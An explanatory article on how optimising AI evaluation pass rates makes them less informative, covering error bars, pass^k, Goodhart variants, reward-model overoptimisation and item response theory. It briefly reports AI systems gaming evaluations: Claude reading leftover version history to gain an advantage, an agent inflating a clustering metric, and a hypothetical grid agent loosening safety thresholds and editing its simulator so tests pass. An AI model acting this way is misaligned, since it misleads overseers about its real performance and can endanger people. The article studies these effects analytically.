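# Goodhart's law in AI evaluation suites: how optimising a pass rate makes it uninformative

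## Evaluation suites, pass rates and Goodhart's law

An evaluation suite is a collection of tasks for measuring what an AI system can do or how it behaves. A grader marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and the pass rate is the share of attempts that pass. Developers use pass rates to compare models and to decide whether a change to a product helped. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, states in its popular form that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law predicts that a pass rate will become a worse measure of a system when developers work to raise it.

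The problem is most severe for agents, meaning language models that call software tools and act over many steps. A test usually checks only part of what an agent did.

### One refund request, from prompt to score

For example, a customer might tell an online shop's support agent that a kettle arrived broken and ask for a refund. To turn this into a task, a tester fixes the inputs (the request, the order in the database, the refund policy and the tools the agent may call) and defines what counts as success. The vocabulary here follows Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, which also includes a refund example.

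Real customers answer questions and change their minds, so a second language model often plays the customer. *τ-bench*, a public test of customer-service agents, works this way. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that the agent talks with the simulated customer under a set of policy rules, and that the retail tasks include returns and exchanges. These tasks use a small invented shop. *CAST* (2026) reports that it has 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, 7 of which can change the records.

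A trial is one attempt at the task. The agent asks for the order number, verifies the customer's identity, looks up the policy, calls the refund tool and tells the customer that the money is on its way. The transcript is the full record of the trial, including each tool call and its result. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the database when the trial ends. The agent can report a refund even when the database doesn't contain one.

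The grader is the code, model or person that decides whether the trial passes, and a task can have several. Anthropic's refund example has four. One piece of code checks that the ticket was resolved and the refund processed. Another checks for the required tool calls, which are an identity check, a refund of no more than 100 and a confirmation message. A third caps the conversation at ten turns. The fourth grader is a language model that applies a written rubric to judge whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and followed the policy it had looked up.

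Someone then has to choose a rule for combining the four verdicts into one, such as requiring all four to pass or requiring a weighted total to clear a threshold. An agent that refunds the kettle correctly in eleven turns fails under the first rule and may well pass under the second, so changing the rule can change the score even when the agent stays the same. The score also describes the model together with its harness, the program that feeds the model inputs and runs its tool calls.

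### Benchmarks and product suites

People use the word "evals" for both benchmarks, which are shared suites for comparing models from different developers, and product suites, which are private and test a single product. Husain and Shankar's guide *AI Evals* illustrates the difference with an agent that cancels orders. Its product suite might check that the agent picked the right order and waited for the cancellation tool to succeed before telling the customer that the order was cancelled. A high score on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, gives little information about either behaviour, because the benchmark doesn't use the shop's systems.

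Public benchmarks and private suites also differ in size and in who can see them. MMLU, a widely used benchmark of general knowledge, has 14,042 questions, while Anthropic advises product teams to start with 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures. Anyone can study a public benchmark or accidentally train a model on it. Outsiders cannot train on a private suite, but the people who write its tasks often also tune the agent and report the score.

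Benchmarks change too, so a score needs the benchmark's version beside it. *SEATauBench* (2026) adapts the *τ-bench* family to Southeast Asian languages, using retail and airline tasks that other researchers had corrected since the original release. The latest member of the family, τ³-bench, adds banking and voice.

### The pass rate and its standard error

Suppose the support agent passes 70 of 100 tasks. Another 100 requests of the same sort would have given a somewhat different count, and the standard error measures the typical size of that chance variation. For a pass rate p on n independent tasks, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

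SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.7 and n = 100, the standard error is √0.0021, or about 4.6 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the pass rate, which here gives 61% to 79%.

If a rival agent scores 75% on the same tasks, its standard error is 4.3 points. If the tester treats the two results as independent, the difference between them has a standard error of √(4.6² + 4.3²) = 6.3 points, so a five-point lead could easily be due to chance. Miller recommends comparing the agents task by task, since the same tasks tend to be hard for both. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference drops to about 4.5 points. Even then, the lead would have to be nearly nine points to be significant at the 95% level.

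The standard error formula relies on the central limit theorem, which describes averages over many independent draws. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using it for suites of fewer than a few hundred tasks. For 100 passes out of 100, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if failure were impossible. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from about 96% to 100%. This method dates from 1927, and *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) includes it in a software package for evaluations.

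Tasks in a suite may also not be independent. A hundred tasks made by rewording twenty refund requests carry less information than a hundred different requests. Miller measured this effect on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, and found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one, which treats the questions as independent. In Miller's worked example, with task difficulty spread evenly, running every task twice cuts the variance of the pass rate by a third. No number of repeats cuts it by more than two thirds, because the remainder comes from which tasks are in the suite.

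The error bar formula assumes that the tasks are a random sample from a larger pool of similar ones. Once a team has spent a month fixing its agent on those same 100 tasks, they no longer represent the pool. The formula does not account for this change. If anything, the error bar gets narrower, because p(1 − p) shrinks as p approaches 1.

### One success or success every time

An agent that passes a task today may fail it tomorrow, since language models choose their words partly at random. Two further measures deal with this. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials passes, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k pass. For an agent with a 75% chance of success on each trial, and k = 3:

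pass@3 = 1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%

pass^3 = 0.75³ ≈ 42%

Both numbers describe the same agent, but the first suits a programmer who can generate three solutions, test each and keep one that works, while the second suits the shop, where every customer gets one trial. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for this kind of work, and *CAST* was still using it in August 2026. To estimate it, a tester runs each task n times and counts the c passes. The tester then calculates the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain only passes, and averages that share over the tasks.

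The 42% figure holds only if the agent has the same 75% chance of passing every task. An agent that always passes three quarters of the tasks and always fails the rest also has a 75% pass rate, but its pass@3 and pass^3 are both 75% as well. *SEATauBench* reports the ratio of pass^k to the plain pass rate as a measure of consistency. With k = 3, this ratio would be 0.56 for the first agent and 1 for the second. Because the pass rate averages over tasks, it can't distinguish an agent that is unreliable on every task from one that always fails the same tasks, and the two need quite different repairs.

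### From monetary targets to measures in general

Goodhart's law began as a remark about central banking. Around 1970 Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, found a fairly stable relation between how much money people and firms hold, their incomes, and interest rates. The Bank used this result as one argument for ending direct controls on bank lending in 1971 and relying on interest rates instead. Over the next two years broad money, a total that includes interest-bearing bank deposits, grew far faster than the relation allowed. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, attributes much of the growth to the new regime itself, under which banks competed so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it again.

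Goodhart noticed a pattern across countries. Such relations became unreliable in most developed economies between 1972 and 1974, but the worst breakdown was almost always in the relation for the definition of money that the central bank had picked as its preferred indicator. In Britain the relation for the narrower measure, M1, held steady while the one for broad money broke down. The measures that central banks had not picked thus served as a very rough comparison group. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), an encyclopaedia entry on his own maxim, Goodhart grants that it rested on "just some limited empirical observation".

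Goodhart offered the law as a joke at a conference in Australia in 1975. In *The ECB and the Conduct of Monetary Policy*, Goodhart (2006) gives its wording as "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The 1997 memoir has a stronger version, in which the regularity "will collapse" when a government relies on it.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later wrote the version of the law most people know: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her article on the auditing of British universities. McIntyre (2000) notes that she was following Keith Hoskin, and calls her version more succinct and general than the original.

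Strathern's version is more general than Goodhart's, but it leaves out the relation between two quantities, such as money and income, and it allows no exceptions where Goodhart claimed only a tendency. Goodhart's version is easier for someone running an evaluation suite to check. The team can look at whether the pass rate still rises and falls with a second quantity it used to track, such as the share of real customers whose refunds arrive.

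Strathern's article adds a point that the monetary story lacks. In her next sentence, she writes that the more people come to expect a 2.1, the upper second-class degree at British universities, "the poorer it becomes as a discriminator of individual performances". Even if every student with a 2.1 has earned it, the grade does not show which of them is better.

### Validity and discrimination

A suite can therefore lose validity, the degree to which its score reflects the capability it is said to measure, or discrimination, its ability to distinguish a better system from a worse one. It often loses both, but it can lose either one alone.

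Suppose that in 20 of the shop's 100 tasks the grader checks only whether the ticket is closed. Two agents learn to close those tickets without paying anyone. On the other 80 tasks, where the grader works, the first agent pays 60 refunds correctly and the second pays 40. The agents score 80% and 60%, but only 60% and 40% of customers got their money. Both scores are 20 points too high, which makes them less valid as measures of how many customers were refunded. They still rank the better agent first, and the gap between them is too large to be explained by chance.

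For the reverse case, repair the graders and fill the suite with simple requests: one item, one payment card, a clear policy. Both agents pass all 100. As a claim about simple refunds, each score is accurate. But the first agent can also handle a half-returned order paid for with two cards and the second cannot, and nothing in the results separates them. Saturation is the name for this state, in which top systems crowd near the ceiling. (If the shop advertises the 100% as skill at refunds in general, validity goes as well. A score is valid only for a particular claim.)

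A benchmark can also separate models poorly when their scores are well below the maximum. Chandrahas reanalysed the MMLU scores of nine language models, up to the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which ranged from 69.4% to 89.9%. After correction for the 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant, even with 14,042 questions. Only total scores were public, so the analysis could not compare the models question by question. Such a comparison might show that some of the three gaps are significant.

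### Who pushes the number up

Four parties can raise a pass rate, and each works on a different part of the process.

The model's trainer changes the model itself. Tasks from a suite, or very similar ones, can enter the training data or supply the reward. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, go further and argue that nothing stands between an evaluation and the model's adaptation to it. That is true where test results feed directly into training. A finished model does not learn from its test score, so somebody has to decide to act on the result.

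A team tuning a product changes the instructions, tools and document retrieval around the model without changing the model itself. Anthropic describes a suite of hard tasks as giving teams "a hill to climb". Much of this work improves the product, but it can also produce an instruction that fixes the kettle task and no other. The team may also be tempted to raise the pass rate by changing the graders, since it usually owns them. Goodhart's encyclopaedia entry describes the same temptation among officials who have set a target and want to show that they met it.

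A developer can raise its published score without changing any system, by choosing which results to publish. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) cites a finding by Singh and colleagues that some providers privately tested many variants on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, and published only the best. The same selection can raise a published pass rate.

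Finally, the agent can raise its own score during the test. Each trial should start from a clean copy of the environment, but in some of Anthropic's internal evaluations, Claude read the version history left by earlier trials and gained an unfair advantage on some tasks.

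## How selecting on a proxy separates it from the goal

A pass rate can diverge from quality for several reasons, which need different fixes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the classification that most later work uses. It defines a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relation between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and it names four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Regressional and extremal effects can arise from selection alone, when someone keeps the options that score well and drops the rest. A causal effect arises when that person also changes the system to raise the score. An adversarial effect requires another party with its own goals.

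### Regressional effects: part of a high score is luck

Every score contains some error, so anyone who picks high scores also favours errors that happened to raise them. For example, a team at the online shop might write many variants of its support agent and run the evaluation suite once on each. A variant's true quality is the pass rate it would get on an endless supply of similar tasks, and its score is that quality plus an error. We assume that quality and error are independent and normally distributed, and that the error averages zero.

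What quality should the team expect from a variant with a given score? For two jointly normal quantities, the best prediction of one from the other is a straight line whose slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the known quantity. The covariance of quality and score is simply var(quality), because the error is independent of quality. The variance of the score is var(quality) + var(error). Therefore

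expected quality = mean + (score − mean) × var(quality) / (var(quality) + var(error))

Suppose the variants' quality has a mean of 60 points and a standard deviation of 3, and the error in their scores has a standard deviation of 4, which is what Miller's formula gives for a 60% pass rate on 150 tasks. Quality then accounts for 9/(9 + 16) = 0.36 of the variance in scores. A variant that scores 70 has an expected quality of 60 + 10 × 0.36 = 63.6, so on average 6.4 of its 10 points above the mean come from luck.

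Picking the top scorer is still the best choice here, since expected quality rises with the score. A rival that scores 65 has an expected quality of 61.8, and the variant that scores 70 has about a 70% chance of being better. But the top score is inflated, so a team that ships this variant and promises 70% will disappoint people.

This holds only if every score has the same error variance. If the team tests one variant on 600 tasks, its error halves to 2 points and the fraction becomes 9/13. A score of 68 on the longer test then implies an expected quality of 65.5, higher than the 63.6 implied by a score of 70 on the shorter one.

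Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is also the easiest to correct. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, recommends using Bayes' rule, which the shrinkage formula applies. The team can estimate the formula's inputs from its own results. The scores have a variance of 25, of which error accounts for 16 and quality for the remaining 9. Alternatively, the team can retest the winner on fresh tasks, where its expected score is 63.6.

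The correction works only if the relation between score and quality stays the same while the team selects. In the other three cases, optimisation changes that relation, so a correction estimated beforehand will be wrong.

### Extremal effects: the relation fails outside its usual range

An extremal effect occurs when selection pushes a system into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Suppose a language model grades a shop's replies to customers for clarity. Among replies of 50 to 150 words, the only range anyone has checked, longer ones explain refunds better and get higher scores. The team then tries several hundred sets of instructions and keeps the one that scores highest. It produces a 900-word reply to a customer who asked when the money would arrive, and the grader scores that reply highly even though its length makes the answer harder to find.

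Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this result can arise. In the first, the proxy leaves out terms that were too small to notice in ordinary cases. In the second, either the system or the instrument measuring it behaves differently past some boundary, as when a wind gauge reads too low above the speeds it was built for. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional effects and this one to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Data from ordinary replies can show how noisy the grader is, but they provide little information about 900-word replies.

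*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent that ran experiments on a system for sorting items into a hierarchy of clusters. Its metric was how coherent the clusters were. The agent found that it could raise coherence by making more and smaller clusters, until the deep levels held single items and the hierarchy was unusable. The engineers limited the number of levels and added a metric for usable clusters, but in 15 runs with more than 150 iterations, no run met all three of their usability criteria at once. They concluded that the criteria conflicted and that further tuning could not fix this.

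### Causal effects: raising the score without its usual cause

The shop's agent normally sends a confirmation message because the refund tool has succeeded, so a grader that looks for the message is a fair check. A team choosing among existing agents by how often they send it will tend to choose good ones. But if the team programs the software to send the message at the end of every conversation, the grader will pass far more trials while customers get no more refunds than before.

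Manheim and Garrabrant call this an intermediary intervention, because the message lay on the causal path from the refund to the verdict and the team set it by hand. They describe two other forms. In a shared-cause intervention, someone changes a factor that affects both the goal and the metric. Their example is a teacher who trains general test-taking skill, after which scores on two tests may correlate less than they used to. In metric manipulation, someone sets the metric directly, as when a teacher alters grades or a product team loosens a grader.

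The intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal even if the share of conversations with a confirmation stays well within the range the team has seen before, rising, for example, from 70% to 85%. This happens even when the team is not mistaken about anything, including how the link worked.

### Adversarial effects: another party with a stake in the score

If a shop wants an agent to pay refunds and announces that it will buy whichever one scores best on a public benchmark, a supplier that wants the contract can train its agent on the benchmark's tasks. Manheim and Garrabrant classify such cases as the "cobra effect", after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

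They also model a less obvious case, in which the other party never touches the measurement. For example, the supplier might have a hundred versions of its agent and offer only those that are both cheap to run and lucky on the benchmark. Cost may be unrelated to score across all hundred, but the shop sees only the offered versions. When it picks a high scorer, it also picks a cheap one, and so uses its own metric to serve the supplier's goal. The agent under test can take the supplier's role if it passes tasks by a shortcut.

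Real cases rarely fit just one category. In the clustering example, the results went bad at an extreme, which suggests an extremal effect, but the agent had also set the number of clusters directly, which looks causal. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn against diagnosing benchmark failures from symptoms alone. Any of the four effects could raise a score without improving quality, so telling them apart takes evidence about the mechanism. Retesting on fresh tasks can reveal luck, examining unusual outputs can reveal extrapolation, and a record of what the team changed can reveal intervention.

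### An experiment with a known "true" reward

The best-known measurement of these effects comes from model training. A reward model is a language model that learns from human comparisons to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers train a second model, the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model acts like a grader in an evaluation suite and is a proxy for what people want.

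In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far a policy can be optimised against a proxy reward model before people start to like its answers less. Collecting enough human labels to measure this would have cost too much, so they replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels, then optimised a GPT-3 policy against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

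They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score, much as a product team keeps the best of n variants. In reinforcement learning, the policy itself changes in response to the proxy score. To measure how far either method had moved the answers, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the new distribution of answers matches the old one and grows as the two separate. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed these curves:

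best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy model and the method. In both formulas, the gold score rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps climbing. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak for best-of-n at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

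With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain from best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. The gain would fall back to zero at roughly 200 billion answers. Best-of-n is a weak optimiser in this sense, because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. With larger proxy models, the gold score peaked higher and declined more slowly. Proxies of every size barely beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy.

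One riddle from the experiment shows detail that the averages hide. The policy was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, the one with the highest proxy score was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in the curves mainly to extremal effects, which arise as the policy moves away from the kind of answers the proxy was trained on. Regressional error alone cannot produce a peak, because expected quality always rises with the score in the shrinkage formula. They expected no adversarial effects from models as weak as the ones they studied, and warned that stronger models might not follow the same curves.

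The experiment's main limit is that the "true" reward was itself a model's score. Of 30,000 answers, the one the proxy scored highest was about a pothole, and the gold model gave it 0.55, more than it gave the answer about a sponge. The curves therefore show how a small model's scores diverge from those of a larger model in the same family. Any gap between the larger model's scores and human judgement is additional.

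### What later experiments added

The same rise and fall occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on preference comparisons, and used GPT-4 to judge which answers won. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length, an obvious possible cause, did not remove the decline.

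Retraining the proxy during optimisation helps, but each extra round adds less. If developers split the same distance into k rounds and collect fresh labels for each, Gao and colleagues calculate that the final gold score rises by βd log k, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from ten to twenty. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that retraining slows overoptimisation with diminishing gains.

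More data helps slowly too. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If that fit is right, the 500-fold increase in data across this range raises the peak by about 40%. For their smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the exact form of the growth is less certain than the fact that it is slow.

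*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies reward models that write out their verdicts. On a fixed set of examples, models that reasoned before answering did better than models that only answered, but this advantage usually reversed once a policy was trained against them. Accuracy on familiar examples did not by itself predict how well a grader would work in training. This experiment also used a learned gold reward, but the lesson applies to product suites too. If a team checks its grader against human labels only once, before tuning begins, it hasn't tested the grader on the harder task of judging outputs tuned against it. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) predicts the same problem in search engines tuned against a single model grader, and recommends using several metrics along with human labels.

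### When the error has a heavy tail

The harm selection can do depends on how often the error is very large. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares heavy and light tails for a score that is the sum of true utility and error.

When a proxy score is the sum of true utility and an independent error, the effect of selecting for high scores depends on the error's tail. If the tail is light enough and utility has no upper bound, expected utility rises without limit as the score threshold rises. If the error has a heavy tail and utility a sufficiently lighter one, expected utility eventually falls back to the average before selection, because options with extremely high scores almost always have ordinary utility and a very large error. A penalty on KL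 divergence, the usual safeguard in training, cannot rule this out. With heavy-tailed error, some policies stay arbitrarily close to the original model and still get an arbitrarily high proxy reward, because they need to produce the rare, hugely overrated answers only slightly more often.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. But light-tailed and independent error should have prevented the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the error is not independent, and that the answers a reward model overrates most tend to be worse than average.

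A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so strictly speaking it has no heavy tail, but something close to one appears when a few variants pass by a shortcut. Suppose the shop has 1,000 variants, of which 990 behave as before. The other 10 exploit a fault in the graders that lets them pass every task, and their average quality is 60. If the team keeps the top 100 scorers, their average quality is 62.9. If it keeps only the top 10, it keeps exactly the 10 that exploit the fault, and the average is 60, the same as with no selection. Without the fault, the top 10 would have averaged 64.8.

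*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives a rough rule for how hard to select when errors are thick-tailed. If the score and the goal have correlation ρ across all options, keeping a smaller share than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about half of the options. At 0.99 it is 14%, and keeping only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Few teams know the correlation between their pass rate and real quality even to one decimal place. The limits are far looser when errors are normally distributed.

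### When optimising a proxy keeps improving the goal

Strathern's version of the law leaves no room for exceptions, but the mathematics supplies several.

The simplest case is the shrinkage example. With independent, normally distributed error, a higher score always means a higher expected quality. But the correlation between score and quality falls from 0.6 across all the shop's variants to about 0.25 among those that score above 70. The expected quality of these top scorers is 64.3, well above the overall mean of 60, yet their scores barely indicate which of them is best. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case benign because the goal keeps improving as the threshold rises, even though the correlation among top scorers goes to zero. In the terms of the previous section, the suite has lost discrimination at the top, but selecting on it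 still raises expected quality.

They also show what happens when the error depends on quality. The slope in the shrinkage formula becomes

(var(quality) + cov) / (var(quality) + var(error) + 2 cov)

where cov is the covariance of quality and error. If the suite tends to overrate bad variants, cov is negative, and once it is below −var(quality) the slope is negative as well. With the shop's numbers this takes a correlation below −0.75 between quality and error. From there on, a higher score predicts a worse agent, without any heavy tail.

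Selecting on a proxy can fail to pick good options even when the proxy's error averages zero at every level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the proxy measures very good and very bad options exactly and middling ones with a lot of noise. Under strict selection, nearly all the top scores belong to middling options whose scores were raised by noise. A suite could behave this way if weak and strong agents each got the same result on every run, while average agents' results varied between runs.

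A cap on the error gives a firmer guarantee. Suppose every variant's score lies within 2 points of its quality. The best variant then scores at most 2 points below its quality. The highest-scoring variant scores at least as much as the best one, and its own quality is at most 2 points below its score, so it is at most 4 points worse than the best. This guarantee requires the cap to hold for every variant, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an error which looks small on tested examples may be much larger for the policies that optimisation reaches. The strictest condition applies to rewards that cannot be hacked. Aouad and colleagues credit it to earlier work by Skalse and others, and it requires the proxy and the goal to rank all policies in the same order, apart from trivial cases.

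Where no such condition holds, the remaining option is to optimise less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a result that it calls Goldilocks' Law. In the paper's setup, an agent pursues a proxy reward and is penalised for moving away from a baseline, which is the best policy available to an agent that knows nothing about its surroundings or its designer's wishes. A weaker penalty means more optimisation pressure. However little information the proxy is allowed to carry about the true goal, there is some proxy and some amount of pressure with which the agent does better than the baseline. With unlimited pressure and a very capable agent, the paper shows that the outcome is catastrophic unless the proxy carries an impractically large amount of information. Its example is a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and earns reward for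 few outages and passed simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass.

The catastrophic half of the result assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another or, in an extended version, that it gives information only about outcomes in the same group. Critics could reasonably object that learned rewards generalise better than this assumption allows. The hopeful half is that a suitable proxy and a safe amount of pressure exist, but the proxy a team already has may not be suitable, and the result gives no way to find the safe amount.

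A proxy score can't show when to stop optimising it. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the proxy score kept rising after the gold score, which stood in for true quality, had peaked. They could locate the peak only because they had the gold score. A product team that tunes against its pass rate has no gold score, so to know when to stop, it needs a second measure of quality that it hasn't tuned against.

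## Why a 70% pass rate can tell more than a 100% one

Tuning an agent against a suite makes the suite easier for that agent. Even if every pass is legitimate, the team then learns less from the suite about whether the next change helped. In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar, who have taught evaluation to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, tell teams to be wary of optimising for high pass rates. They write that a team that passes 100% is probably not challenging its system enough, while a 70% pass rate "might indicate a more meaningful evaluation". The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) called the tip "useful and surprising" in *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*.

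This advice is a rule of thumb from practice. Husain and Shankar give it in an answer about development budgets and cite no experiment for the 70% figure. They warn at the start of their guide that its opinions hold in most cases but are not universal truths. The statistics of testing support part of the advice and also show where it fails.

### How much one task reveals about ability

Item response theory, which grew out of educational testing, relates the chance of passing a question to the ability of whoever is answering it. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply a common version of it to language models:

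p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here p is the chance of passing, θ is the agent's ability and b is the task's difficulty, measured on the same scale. An agent whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. The task's discrimination, a, sets how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability.

The slope of this curve is a × p(1 − p), so a small gain in ability changes the chance of passing most when p is 50% and hardly at all when p is near 0% or 100%. The result of a single trial also has a variance, which is p(1 − p). Fisher information, the standard measure of how precisely data can pin down an unknown quantity, is the square of the slope divided by the variance:

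I = [a p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = a² p(1 − p)

With a = 1, a task provides 0.25 units of information at a 50% chance of passing, 0.21 at 70%, 0.09 at 90% and 0.0099 at 99%. Information from independent tasks adds up, so the number of tasks needed to detect a given small gain in ability is inversely proportional to p(1 − p). Compared with 70%, a team needs about 2.3 times as many tasks at 90% and about 21 times as many at 99%.

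*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives the intuition that a result carries little information when a model is almost certain to pass or almost certain to fail the task. The most informative tasks are the ones whose results are hardest to predict.

By the formula, a task gives the most information when its pass rate is 50%. At 30% or 70%, it gives 84% of that maximum, and at about 15% or 85%, it gives half. The formula therefore supports a broad middle range of pass rates, not 70% specifically.

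### Why the smaller standard error does not help

As a pass rate approaches 100%, its standard error shrinks, but the improvement the team is looking for shrinks faster, so that improvement is harder to detect on an easy suite.

Suppose a change to the shop's support agent raises its ability just enough to increase a 70% chance of passing a task to 75%. In the logistic model with a = 1, the same gain multiplies the odds of passing any task by 9/7, whatever its difficulty. The table shows the effect on four suites of 100 tasks. Within each suite, every task has the same chance of passing.

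| Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Rise, in points | Standard error before, in points | Rise ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56.3% | 6.3 | 5.0 | 1.25 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 5.0 | 4.6 | 1.09 |
| 90% | 92.0% | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.68 |
| 99% | 99.2% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.22 |

The standard error is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, while the rise is roughly proportional to p(1 − p). The standard error on the 99% suite is therefore less than a quarter of its size on the 70% suite, but the rise is less than a twentieth.

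Miller gives a formula for how many tasks a comparison needs. The formula implies that the team would need about 1,250 trials of each version of the agent at a 70% pass rate, 3,060 at 90% and 28,500 at 99% to have an 80% chance of detecting this gain at the usual 5% significance level. (The ratios between these numbers are slightly above 2.3 and 21 because the gain is not vanishingly small.) Even at 70%, a team with 100 tasks would have to run each one 12 or 13 times per version to detect a five-point improvement reliably.

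An agent that passes 100 trials out of 100 could plausibly have a true pass rate of 97% or of 99.99%, and its odds of passing are about 300 times higher in the second case. A perfect score therefore sets a lower bound on the agent's ability but no upper bound. Anthropic describes how this misled Qodo, a code-review company that was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5. Its single-attempt coding tests missed the model's gains on longer and more complex work. Qodo then built a new suite of agent tasks, which showed the progress much more clearly.

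### What results from agent benchmarks add

The logistic model is an assumption, so the claim that tasks of medium difficulty separate agents better needs testing. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tested it on eight public benchmarks with published results for every agent on every task. The study ranked new agents using only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had passed, then compared that ranking with the one from the full benchmark. It then did the same with an equal number of tasks chosen in other ways.

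A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings agree completely. Tasks of medium difficulty averaged 0.91, randomly chosen tasks 0.82 and the hardest tasks 0.64. When nearly every agent fails, the few passes are mostly due to chance.

The easiest tasks did almost as well as the medium-difficulty ones, at 0.89, although the formula treats very easy and very hard tasks alike. Ndzomga's explanation is that several of the benchmarks consist mostly of hard tasks, so their easiest tasks are largely the ones that about half of the agents pass. The two selections shared only 14% of their tasks on USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, and there the medium-difficulty tasks ranked agents clearly better.

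These results support the theory more than they support the figure of 70%. Ndzomga calls the 30–70% band a practical heuristic, and it can't be used on every benchmark, because some have too few tasks in that range. SciCode, a test of scientific programming, had only four out of 65. Each pass rate in this experiment is also the share of a varied group of agents that passed a task. If half of them pass, it might be because the strong agents always pass and the weak ones always fail. Such a task helps to rank the whole group, but it can't show whether one strong agent has improved.

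How informative a task is therefore depends on the agent taking it. Hofmann and colleagues simulated a model improving over 50 stages of training and calculated how informative each question in HellaSwag, a common-sense test, was. Very easy questions were the most informative at the start and very difficult ones at the end. A suite well matched to the shop's agent this spring may be too easy for it by autumn, even if the tasks don't change.

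The pass rate also leaves out the task's discrimination, a, which is squared in the formula. A task with a = 2 and a 90% chance of passing carries 0.36 units of information, more than the 0.21 of a task with a = 1 and a 70% chance. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that the vast majority of questions in three safety benchmarks (AIR-Bench 2024, SafetyBench and WMDP-Bio) carried little information for a model of median ability. A small number of questions with high discrimination carried most of the information.

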